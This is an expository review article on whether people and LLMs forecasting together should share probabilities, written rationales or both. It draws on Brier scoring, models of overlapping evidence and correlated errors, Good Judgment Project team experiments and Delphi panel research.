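# Do shared rationales help or hurt when humans and AI systems forecast together?

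## What a rationale adds to a forecast, and what sharing it can cost

A forecast is a probability or number, stated for a future event or quantity, that others can later check. "There is a 70% chance that the government falls before December" is a forecast, but "The government is in trouble" isn't, because no later fact would settle it. Forecasters often attach a rationale, which gives their written reasons for the number, including the evidence they found, how often similar events have happened before (the base rate), and arguments for and against. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, can produce both forecasts and rationales. When a person and an LLM work on the same question, each can show the other a number, the reasons, or both, and the choice may change how accurate they are.

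The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both possibilities, so the same forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. That version runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Researchers use both versions, so readers need to know which one a study used to interpret its scores.

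A person forecasting with an AI system can see its number, its reasons, both, or neither, and the same four arrangements are possible when an LLM reads a person's forecast. Sharing only the reasons is the one arrangement that gives the reader something to learn from without a number to copy. But a rationale can still reveal roughly what the number is, for example by ending with "so this is very likely."

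### What the reasons reveal

Suppose a person and an AI system are forecasting whether a coalition government will fall by December, and both start from even odds (1:1). Both have read that the junior partner is threatening to quit the coalition. Suppose such a threat is four times as probable if the government is going to fall as if it is not. The threat then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which means it multiplies the odds by 4. The person has also heard from a friend in parliament that party managers are cancelling members' leave (ratio 2), and the AI system has found a local newspaper report that the junior partner is already choosing candidates (ratio 3).

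The person's odds are then 4 × 2 = 8:1, or 89%, and the AI system's are 4 × 3 = 12:1, or 92%. If the three pieces of evidence are otherwise independent, someone who had all of them would have odds of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:1, or 96%.

Now give the person only the 92%. Multiplying the two sets of odds yields 96:1, or 99%, which is too high because it counts the coalition partner's threat twice. Averaging the two forecasts in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up) yields 91%, which is too low because it counts each side's private evidence at only half its weight. A cleverer formula would not rescue the person, since the same two numbers fit very different situations. The right joint odds are 96 divided by the likelihood ratio of whatever the two forecasters share:

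| Ratio of the shared evidence | Person's private evidence | AI system's private evidence | Right joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing in common) | 8 | 12 | 99% |
| 4 (the example) | 2 | 3 | 96% |
| 8 | 1 (nothing new) | 1.5 | 92% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 86% |

In every row the person's forecast is 89% and the AI system's is 92%, so only their reasons show which row applies. In the last row, both forecasters hold the same strong evidence, but each also privately knows something that points mildly the other way, so the right answer is lower than either forecast.

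Once the reasons have shown which evidence two forecasters share, the probability is still useful because it shows how strongly the other forecaster weighed the rest. A person who reads about the newspaper report but sees no probability has to judge the report's strength alone, and might put its ratio at 2 (a joint forecast of 94%) or at 5 (98%). A person who also sees the 92% can calculate the ratio the other forecaster used, since dividing the total odds of 12:1 by the factor of 4 for the threat leaves 3 for the report.

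*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a general model. Experts report one at a time, after seeing all earlier reports. Each expert's evidence is a sum of small independent pieces, or "atoms", some of which other experts also hold. An expert's evidence therefore has a part that is redundant with what earlier experts held and a part that is new. The overlap parameter, ρ, is the share of one expert's evidence that any other expert also has.

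If experts report only numbers, expert number *t* does best by adding up the log-likelihood ratios behind all *t* forecasts and multiplying the sum by 1/(1 + (*t* − 1)ρ). This factor discounts all the evidence equally for average overlap. If experts also report rationales, the expert can add up only the new parts of the evidence, without a discount. The joint belief then moves further from the starting odds, on average toward the truth, than it can with numbers alone. Rationales make no difference when ρ = 0, because nothing overlaps and simple addition is already right, or when ρ = 1, because everyone has the same evidence.

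The formulas give the gain in units of the evidence that a single expert holds. At ρ = 0.5, two experts who exchange only numbers have 1.33 units between them, and two who also exchange reasons have 1.5. For a pair, the difference never exceeds about 0.17, whatever the value of ρ. Ten experts at ρ = 0.5 have 1.8 units if they exchange only numbers, and between 2.0 and 5.5 if they also exchange reasons, depending on how much new evidence the later experts add. In this model, the average benefit looks modest for one person with one assistant, but a panel could gain far more.

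These results are theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work. Their assumptions idealize both kinds of reader. The reader who sees only numbers knows exactly how much the experts' evidence overlaps on average and discounts accordingly, which few people consulting an AI system could do. The reader who also sees rationales gets a complete and honest account of the evidence and separates old from new perfectly. An LLM's written reasons may leave out something that influenced its forecast, or include an argument that did not. The theoretical model also doesn't cover experts who share their reasons but withhold their numbers. One feature does apply directly to practice: a rationale helps only in combination with another rationale, so people who have not worked out why they believe 89% have nothing to compare with the AI system's reasons.

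This problem is much older than LLMs. *Combining Overlapping Information* analysed a decision maker whose experts' opinions depend on shared information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) set out two benchmarks for such a decision maker. One is an ideal aggregator that has all the forecasters' information and so sets the upper limit on performance, and the other is a realistic aggregator that learns that information only through their forecasts. In this framework, a forecaster's information includes only what the forecaster actually used, so two people who read the same article can still have different information. The same presumably applies to a person and an LLM with identical search results.

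### What shared errors cost

The case against sharing starts from the reason for averaging forecasts in the first place. If several people err in different directions, their mistakes partly cancel. Let *n* forecasters each have errors with variance σ², and let ρ now stand for the error correlation, meaning how far any two of them tend to be wrong in the same direction. ("Error" here is distance from the true value of a quantity, or from the probability that all the available evidence would support.) The variance of the sum of their errors is *n*σ² from the individual terms plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

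σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

If ten forecasters each typically err by 20 points, their average errs by 6.3 points when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and by 14.8 points when ρ is 0.5. In the second case, adding more people barely helps, because the error can never fall below 20 × √0.5, or 14.1 points, and the ten together are only as accurate as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent forecasters. The model of overlapping evidence uses the same expression and gives the same figure for ten experts who exchange only numbers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits for experts with correlated errors and called them "remarkably low".

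Sharing forecasts can raise ρ, since people who see the same number tend to move towards it. It may also make each forecaster more accurate, and the formula gives the improvement needed to offset the rise in ρ. If sharing takes the ten forecasters from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.5, their individual errors must fall from 20 points to about 8.5 to keep the average as accurate as it was. That is a large improvement, but real crowds do not start at ρ = 0, and a smaller rise in ρ would need a smaller improvement.

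The formula also leaves out bias, the error that everyone shares from the start and that averaging can't remove. Discussion can hide this bias. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that after people learn one another's estimates, the estimates cluster more tightly around the common value, so the group appears to agree on a value that may be far from the truth.

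AI assistance can make forecasters' errors more alike if many people consult the same few models, or models that err alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older LLMs from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro describes as typical of members of human crowds. Under the formula, three models with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

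That comparison probably exaggerates how similar the errors are. Spiro's measure of error is the forecast minus the outcome, 0 or 1, so the same outcome enters both errors and makes them look alike. If two forecasters have entirely separate clues, each right three times in four, on questions where either outcome is equally likely, both will report the 75% or 25% that their clue supports. Their errors would correlate at 0.75 even though they share no evidence.

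*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence that LLMs duplicate one another. It used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to test every permitted way of drawing five forecasts from a pool of five models. The best team contained GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but dropping either lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping Grok 4, which was only third best on its own, lowered the score by about 1.7 points because its forecasts were less like the others'. The sample is small and the estimates have no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

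For a person with an AI assistant, the more relevant correlation is the one between human and AI errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when someone who does not know how good an AI system is can use its forecast and be sure of doing no worse than they would alone. If the AI's errors tend to run opposite to the person's, a safe rule for using its forecast always exists, provided the AI has some minimum skill. If the errors tend to run the same way, a safe rule exists only when the AI is good enough, and the person's own forecast noisy enough, to outweigh the overlap. A person who does know how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth can benefit from any new information in them.

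Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with GPT-5's and found that the errors were positively correlated, both on event questions and on predictions of results from 43 social science survey experiments, where the correlation was 0.22. Prompts that told the model to think differently from people weakened the correlation in several cases, but turned it negative in only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task. The caution about shared outcomes also applies to the event questions here. The theoretical point that a bare number from a source of unknown quality is hard to use safely does not depend on these data.

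### Anchoring and justified updating

People who see an AI system's forecast usually shift towards it, and we can't tell from the shift alone whether they have made a mistake. Anchoring means moving towards a number more than the information behind it warrants. A justified update matches the new information, and the model of overlapping evidence lets us calculate its exact size from the evidence that the other forecaster has and the person lacks. In the example, that evidence is the newspaper report, which multiplies the odds by 3 and takes the person from 89% to 96%.

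The justified forecast of 96% is higher than the AI system's own 92%, so a person who moved all the way to 92% would look highly deferential but would have moved too little. In the last row of the table, the justified move is down, from 89% to 86%, even though the visible number is higher than 89%. Weight of advice, a common measure, is the share of the distance to an adviser's number that a person moves. It can't show whether they should have moved that far, because judging that requires either known evidence or a set of outcomes to check against.

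Spiro offers a workable test of the second kind, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's forecast before the release with its forecast from February 2023, and tested whether the change was related to the old forecast's distance from the eventual outcome or its distance from the LLMs' forecast. Taken alone, the change correlated with the direction of the LLMs' forecasts (0.20), which could easily be mistaken for AI influence. When the regression included both distances, the community's forecasts had clearly moved towards the outcome (a coefficient of 0.061), but any additional movement towards the LLMs' forecasts was not clearly different from zero (0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073).

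This is weak evidence that people resisted moving toward the LLM forecasts. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The LLM forecasts also came from 2025-era models, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. And the Metaculus community was far more accurate than any of the three models (a Brier score of 0.084 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.161 for the best model), so its members had little reason to defer to them. The method is more useful than the result because it separates changes that bring a forecast closer to the truth from changes that only bring it closer to the LLM's forecast.

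### Individual accuracy and crowd accuracy

Sharing rationales can make each forecaster more accurate but make the group's average forecast less accurate. Aitchison and colleagues set out an identity in which the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. The group's error therefore rises when sharing reduces the variance by more than it reduces the average individual error.

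Suppose two forecasters give 60% and 80% to an event that then happens. On the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Their joint forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is 0.01 better because they disagreed. If they instead talk and both settle on 69%, the average individual score improves from 0.10 to 0.096. The joint score worsens from 0.09 to 0.096, because the disagreement is gone and the average forecast has fallen by one percentage point. Many platforms use the crowd median, the middle forecast, instead of the average. The identity does not hold exactly for medians, but the same trade-off can arise.

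In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang tracked what users of Estimize, a website for forecasts of company earnings, viewed before making an estimate. The more public information users viewed, the less weight they gave to what they knew privately. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it missed useful private knowledge. According to Washington University in St. Louis, the consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's estimates, and 64% of the time when they could not. In Mendoza College of Business' *Following the crowd*, Da describes the extreme case, in which everybody copies one influential user and the consensus just repeats that user's forecast. A popular AI assistant could plausibly have the same influence.

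The trade-off is not inevitable. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reports conflicting findings on social influence more broadly, with groups gaining in some experiments and herding in others. In a cancer diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that AI help can raise both individual and committee accuracy. People who had AI assistance for their first 15 cases and then worked alone on 15 more were right 88% of the time on the later cases, and a committee of them 93%, compared with 78% and 82% without any AI. A third group, with a different pattern of assistance, scored 82% individually and 86% as a committee. Although diagnosis is not forecasting, the result suggests that timing may matter, because the group with the largest gains had learned from the AI and then made its judgments without it.

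Which kind of accuracy matters depends on who uses the forecast. Someone who consults an assistant and acts on the result cares only about one final number. Whether thousands of other people's forecasts leaned the same way should matter a great deal to anyone who pools them, but it doesn't affect that individual user.

What people share also matters. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) includes an analysis of 6,608 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme in which volunteers, many of them in teams, forecast geopolitical events. After allowing for question difficulty and forecaster skill, two people with the same training were wrong together no more often than two with different training. Two people on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two from different teams. Teams may not have been random groups, so this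 association doesn't prove that seeing the forecasts caused the shared errors. But the results fit the idea that people can learn a common method without losing their independence, and that seeing each other's forecasts is more likely to reduce it.

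## Teams in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project compared people who forecast alone, people who also saw other forecasters' numbers, and people who exchanged reasons in teams. It was one of five university-based groups in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported on the first two years, when volunteers answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked.

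In Year 1, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups of about 177. Independent forecasters worked alone. "Crowd-belief" forecasters also worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts, so this condition tests the effect of sharing numbers without rationales. Team forecasters worked in groups of up to 25 on a website where they could post rationales, criticise one another's arguments and share news. In each condition, some people had no training, some took a 45-minute module on probability (look for base rates, average several estimates, beware of overconfidence), and some took a module on imagining alternative scenarios. In Year 2, the researchers dropped the crowd-belief condition and the scenario module, and limited teams to 15 people.

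The forecasters differed from the general public. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of tests to join, and 83% were men. They received a flat payment regardless of accuracy, although leaderboards showed who was doing best.

### Accuracy alone, with numbers and in teams

In Year 1, team members were more accurate than crowd-belief forecasters (t = 5.52), who were more accurate than people working alone (t = 5.92). A t value is the difference between two groups divided by its standard error, and values this large make chance a very unlikely explanation for either gap. If the groups were about equal in size, each gap is roughly a third of a standard deviation in individual accuracy, so just seeing other people's numbers brought about half of the total improvement. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012), an early report on the same data,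 pointed out that this is not what one would expect if people simply anchored on the numbers they saw.

The benefits also depended on how long a question had been open. These are average Year 1 Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Training | Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
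| None | Crowd-belief | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| None | Team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Probability | Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Probability | Crowd-belief | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Probability | Team | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Among untrained forecasters, seeing the crowd's numbers improved scores by only 0.01 or 0.02 at any stage. Teams had no advantage over the group that saw the crowd's numbers in the first week but led it by 0.08 in the last. That gap is about the difference between giving 61% to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question, which scores about 0.30, and giving it 67%, which scores about 0.22.

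People with probability training gained more from seeing the distribution of the crowd's forecasts than people with scenario training did. In the last week, the crowd-belief condition improved on working alone by 0.06 for those with probability training, compared with 0.10 for teams. People with scenario training gained only 0.01 or 0.02 from the crowd's forecasts. Perhaps this is because probability training had told people to average several estimates, so they knew how to use a distribution. Given the size of the groups, the difference could also be chance.

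The teams' lead may have grown because it takes time to gather evidence and argue about it. But the reason may simply be that decisive news often arrives late in a question's forecasting period, and a single teammate who notices it can tell the others.

Mellers and colleagues also split the Brier score into components, two of which reflect skill. Calibration measures whether events that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well people separate events that happen from events that don't. Someone who always forecasts the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Teams had better resolution than independent forecasters in both years, and better calibration in Year 2. Resolution requires evidence about the particular case, so the pattern suggests that team members knew more, or used what they knew better, and had not merely become more cautious.

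Within teams, people who wrote more comments were more accurate. The correlation between the number of comments and the Brier score was −0.19 in Year 1 and −0.22 in Year 2 (negative because lower scores are better). This is weak evidence for the value of reasons, because the number of comments accounts for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy and the correlation is for the people who wrote the comments, not those who read them. Conscientious forecasters probably write more and forecast better anyway. A count also doesn't measure the quality of the comments, which other researchers have studied by having people rate rationales from this tournament.

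Teams did not do better than individuals on every question. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian between September and December 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. The South Korean coast guard then caught a Chinese fisherman fishing illegally, and on December 11 he stabbed one of its officers to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

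Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would produce those scores, so the teams were only slightly more confident in the wrong answer. This doesn't prove groupthink, because events with a true probability of 15% do happen, and when they do, a well-reasoned forecast scores worse than a vaguer one. However, the question does illustrate the harm from correlated errors, because when a whole team agrees on a sensible base rate, no member's forecast offsets the miss.

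### Whether the reasons caused the gain

Random assignment supports the claim that being in one of these teams made people more accurate. It doesn't establish that reading rationales did so, because the teams differed from the other groups in many ways at once:

| What differed in the teams | How the researchers dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Which questions people chose | Standardised scores within each question |
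| When people first forecast | Controlled for the date |
| How often people updated | Controlled for the number of forecasts |
| How long people deliberated | Modelled it, using Year 2 data |
| Training in group work | No separate test |
| Team scores and encouragement from teammates | No separate test |
| Shared news articles | No separate test |
| No systematic display of others' numbers | No separate test |

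Team members received substantial training in group work, learning how to explain forecasts, offer constructive criticism and hold one another to high standards of evidence. They received this training in addition to any in probability or scenarios, so even the "untrained" teams had received advice that independent forecasters had not.

The last row of the table complicates the comparison with crowd-belief forecasters. Ideally, one group would see numbers and the other would see the same numbers plus reasons. In the tournament, team members could share reasons but didn't see the organised display of everyone's forecasts that crowd-belief forecasters had. They could still mention their probabilities in comments, so they weren't limited to sharing reasons. If the display was useful in itself, as the crowd-belief results suggest, the difference between the two conditions may understate how much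 adding reasons to the display would help.

Mellers and colleagues examined updating more closely than any other confound. Team members made about 1.5 forecasts per question in Year 1, compared with 1.3 in the other two groups. After the researchers controlled for the number of forecasts and the date of the first one, the team effect remained large in both years (t = −10.99 and −7.03), as did the crowd-belief effect in Year 1 (t = −6.72).

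Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who had taken part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Team membership correlated at −0.30 with the standardised Brier score. They then fitted a model in which teams could affect accuracy directly, by making people update more, or by making them deliberate longer. The direct effect was −0.19. Multiplying the coefficients along the other two routes gives about −0.04 for updating and −0.05 for deliberation, so together they account for roughly a third of the total effect.

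The other two thirds includes any effect of rationales, but also the effects of training in group work, any motivation that clicks and minutes do not capture, and the news. The adjustment may also remove too much. If a teammate's argument makes someone reconsider and enter a new forecast, the extra update is part of how the argument helped.

Shared news is a slightly different kind of confound because a rationale normally includes evidence. In the coalition example, the local newspaper report was the most useful part of the AI system's rationale. We can't tell from the tournament whether just a link to the report would have been enough, or whether people also needed an explanation of why it mattered. An AI assistant could supply both, but its users wouldn't automatically have the teammates, team scores and months of mutual encouragement that the volunteers had.

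Researchers also dispute whether the original analysis measured skill properly. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data with item response theory, a family of models that estimates a person's ability separately from features of the questions. They reached different conclusions about teams and training once they controlled for extraneous variables. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers summarises their objection that some volunteers may have looked more accurate than they were by "gaming" the tournament, since they chose which questions to answer and when. Mellers plans to address the dispute through a joint project with the critics.

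The objection has some merit, especially about timing, because a person who waits before forecasting faces an easier problem. But the original paper standardised scores within questions and controlled for the date of the first forecast, and teams also did better when it compared forecasts made at the same stage of a question. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) adds that teams beat individuals in all four years of the tournament. Chance is unlikely to explain a result repeated that often, although the same rules could have produced the same bias every year. The advantage of teams therefore seems probable, but its size is uncertain.

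### Superforecasters and how the better teams talked

At the end of Year 1, the project put its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in five elite teams of 12. In Year 2, these "superforecasters" scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, 0.19 in the middle two weeks and 0.07 in the last, on the 0-to-2 scale. Ordinary teams with probability training scored 0.40, 0.28 and 0.16. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reported that the elite forecasters stayed highly accurate for two years running, although one would have expected some of their early success to be luck.

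A team of excellent forecasters should do well even if its members never speak. Members of elite teams also worked far harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. To separate the effect of the team from the talent of its members, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, used a regression discontinuity design. They compared forecasters whose Year 1 scores were just high enough to earn an invitation to an elite team with those who just missed, on the assumption that the two groups were otherwise nearly identical.

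An invitation improved Year 2 accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.035. The estimate counts everyone invited, including those who declined, so it doesn't depend on whether keener forecasters were more likely to accept. It barely changed when Horowitz and colleagues controlled for other measures of Year 1 accuracy and participation.

This is good evidence that joining an elite team helped people who were already good. It does not compare teamwork with working alone, because the people just below the cutoff included both independent forecasters and members of ordinary teams. Those who joined an elite team also gained highly skilled teammates, a flattering title and, in some cases, training that was new to them. The benefit of ordinary teams looks smaller in the same paper. Averaged over Years 2 and 3, ordinary teams were only slightly more accurate than individuals,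 a more modest result than the paper's conclusion that teams "far outperformed" them.

Horowitz and colleagues found that members of elite teams posted more explanations, wrote longer first ones, and kept writing after the first exchange. Elite teams also spread the writing more evenly. On about half of the questions in ordinary teams, the most prolific member posted at least eight times as many explanations as the average member. In elite teams, the ratio was typically between three and six. Teams in which a larger share of members commented were more accurate, even after the researchers controlled for training and elite status, although the benefit levelled off once around 40% of members commented.

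Two comments from the elite and ordinary teams' discussions show how much shared rationales can differ. One forecaster used a price's past volatility to estimate about a 14% chance that it would reach 105, noted that option prices implied about 10%, linked to the calculation and asked for criticism. Another followed a teammate's lead with a forecast of 55% and mentioned that recent news on the question was hard to find. Readers of the first comment can check its assumptions and see where the estimate might fail. The second contains little beyond another person's number, so counting it as independent support means counting the same opinion twice.

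To study such differences across thousands of comments, the researchers used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Of its 45 topics, one captured references to teammates, one information sharing, and one probabilistic reasoning. In elite teams, none of these three was clearly associated with better accuracy on its own, but explanations that combined references to teammates with either of the other two were. The coefficient was 2.86 (standard error 1.15) for the combination with information sharing and 2.21 (standard error 1.18) for the combination with probabilistic reasoning. The second result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ordinary teams did not show the same relationship.

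A model with 45 topics offers many chances to find a pattern, so these coefficients are a weak basis for a theory. The result does make sense, though, as people seem to do best when they engage with someone else's reasoning and add some of their own, rather than just saying they agree with a teammate. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of new information from that of better analysis of the same information, which would take a different kind of study.

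### Team forecasts once aggregated

Most of these results concern individual accuracy, which can improve even when the crowd's accuracy does not. Testing whether teams improve the crowd's accuracy therefore requires comparing the combined forecast of people in teams with that of people working alone.

Ungar and colleagues made that comparison with the Year 1 data and found that the averaged forecasts of team members were much more accurate than those of independent forecasters. So the teams gained more from individual accuracy than they lost from any loss of diversity. However, the simple average of the team forecasts was less accurate than a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast.

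Teams became more accurate than the market after the researchers improved the way they combined forecasts. They gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had scored well on tests of intelligence, knowledge and numeracy, and they "extremized" the average by moving it away from 50%. One way to extremize is to raise the odds to a power. Squaring odds of 3:1 (75%), for example, gives 9:1 (90%). Extremizing helps because people who know little about a question sensibly stay near 50% and pull the average towards it, and because different people may have different evidence for the same answer.

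How much to extremize a pooled forecast should depend on how much evidence the forecasters have already shared, since shared evidence should count only once. Ungar and colleagues note that when everyone gives the same forecast, one could argue against extremizing it. Similarly, when forecasters use the same AI assistant, pooling their forecasts with a formula tuned on independent forecasters could make the result overconfident.

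In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared markets with polls on a larger scale, with more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. They randomly assigned people to trade in a market, estimate probabilities alone, or estimate them in teams. The researchers left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so their skill can't explain the results. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. Team polls beat the market when the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result.

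The team polls' advantage over markets was largest at the start of long questions, and the two were roughly level in the last few weeks. In Year 1, by contrast, the teams' lead over independent forecasters was largest at the end. Independent forecasters fall behind as news arrives because they don't learn what others know, while traders can learn from the price, which reflects late news quickly.

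According to the blog Entropic Thoughts, researchers who split forecasting accuracy into bias, information and noise (random variation in people's judgments) found that teams improved accuracy mostly by reducing noise and less by adding information. Teammates may, for instance, stop one another from overreacting to minor news. If the finding is right, part of the benefit to individuals should disappear when many forecasts are averaged, because averaging already cancels random noise.

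The clearest evidence against the idea that good forecasters need one another's reasons comes from Year 4. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared elite forecasters who worked in teams with elite forecasters who traded individually in a market, and made the same comparison for crowds of ordinary forecasters about three times as large. The elite crowds were clearly more accurate than the ordinary ones, but the teams and the markets were statistically tied. Elite traders, who learned from one another mainly through the market price, together forecast about as well as elite teams that could discuss their reasons. The elite teams' accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that sharing rationales helps, although the reasons may still have helped, since the market also rewarded and combined forecasts differently.

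## Delphi panels and crowd experiments

A Delphi panel exchanges forecasts and reasons without the teammates, team scores and group training that make the Good Judgment teams hard to interpret. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, developed the method in the 1950s to get better forecasts for the defence sector. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, describe the usual procedure:

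1. Each panellist privately gives a forecast, and often a rationale.
2. A facilitator collects the answers and sends everyone anonymous feedback. It may contain only the panel's mean or median, or also the panellists' reasons and how confident they are.
3. Each panellist privately revises the forecast or leaves it alone.
4. The facilitator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing much, then combines the final forecasts, usually with equal weights.

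Researchers can vary only the feedback in the second step, which comes much closer to isolating the effect of sharing reasons than anything in the tournament does.

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of independent judgments in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright warn that the studies differ in the panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback, so the tallies can't be used to tell which feedback works best. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2011) also found that, on an estimation task, Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of people's prior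 estimates.

### Numbers, reasons or a second look

If panellists see only the panel's median and move towards it without passing it, the median doesn't change. Suppose five panellists forecast 40%, 50%, 60%, 75% and 85%, and the available evidence supports about 80%. The median is 60%, and it stays there however far the others move towards it. The mean can still improve. If the two most accurate panellists don't move and the two lowest move halfway to the median, the mean rises from 62% to 65%. But the median improves only if someone at or below 60% moves above it, and an argument from the panellist at 85% might persuade them to.

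Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, asked people to forecast economic and political events under three Delphi-like procedures that differed in whether they gave feedback and what kind. Accuracy rose in all three, including the control condition with no feedback. So just reconsidering a question can improve a forecast, and a study that compares only a panel's first and last rounds will overstate the effect of feedback.

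According to the blog post *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), which summarises Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, people who received reasons changed their answers less often, but became more accurate when they did. This is roughly how justified updating should look, since readers who find an argument weak have no reason to change their forecast. This doesn't show that reasons produce a larger total improvement. If 30% of panellists change their forecasts and gain 4 points each, the panel gains an average of 1.2 points per person, the same as if 60% change and gain 2 points each.

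Two other experiments, both summarised in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), compared kinds of feedback more directly. Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, found that feedback improved accuracy over no feedback, whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. Best (1974) found that a Delphi group given both statistics and rationales was more accurate than one given statistics alone. Best's comparison is more useful for an AI assistant that already shows a number, because it tests what reasons add, but it is a single experiment from half a century ago.

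Fish (2020) collected 2,298 reasons that panellists gave for changing their scores in three health-related Delphi surveys. The most common was having had time to reflect (482), followed by thinking about other people's views (424), including 291 that mentioned seeing other participants' scores. These surveys sought agreement on which health outcomes mattered, not forecasts, and people may not know why they changed their minds. Still, the answers about time to reflect are consistent with the improvement in Rowe and Wright's control condition.

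### The pull of a majority

Bolger and Wright (2011) review social psychology research in *Improving the Delphi process* and argue that panellists feel some pull towards the consensus even when they are anonymous. Panellists may also treat another person's confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise. An experiment in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a Delphi-like procedure in which people saw only a summary of the group's answers. Their answers moved substantially closer together even on purely logical questions, where a stranger's answer contains no private information about the world. The group's final performance depended heavily on whether the question was tricky, meaning that people were likely to answer it confidently but wrongly.

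Reasons might protect people from a mistaken majority or make that majority more persuasive. Bolger and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about upcoming events, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. After giving an answer, a rationale and a confidence level, each person saw between 6 and 18 other answers with rationales. Two thirds of these disagreed with the participant, whichever answer the participant had chosen. Participants could then revise their responses.

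The rationales came from an earlier group of 30 people. In the low-diversity version, everyone on the same side gave the same argument in different words. In the high-diversity version, each side had three different arguments. A careful reader should give much less weight to one argument repeated by eight people than to three separate arguments. But diversity by itself had no clear effect on how often participants changed their answers (coefficient −0.056, standard error 0.146), although it did interact with group size. The result gives little reason to think that people discount repeated arguments properly. This is a concern with AI assistants, which can easily generate several wordings of one point.

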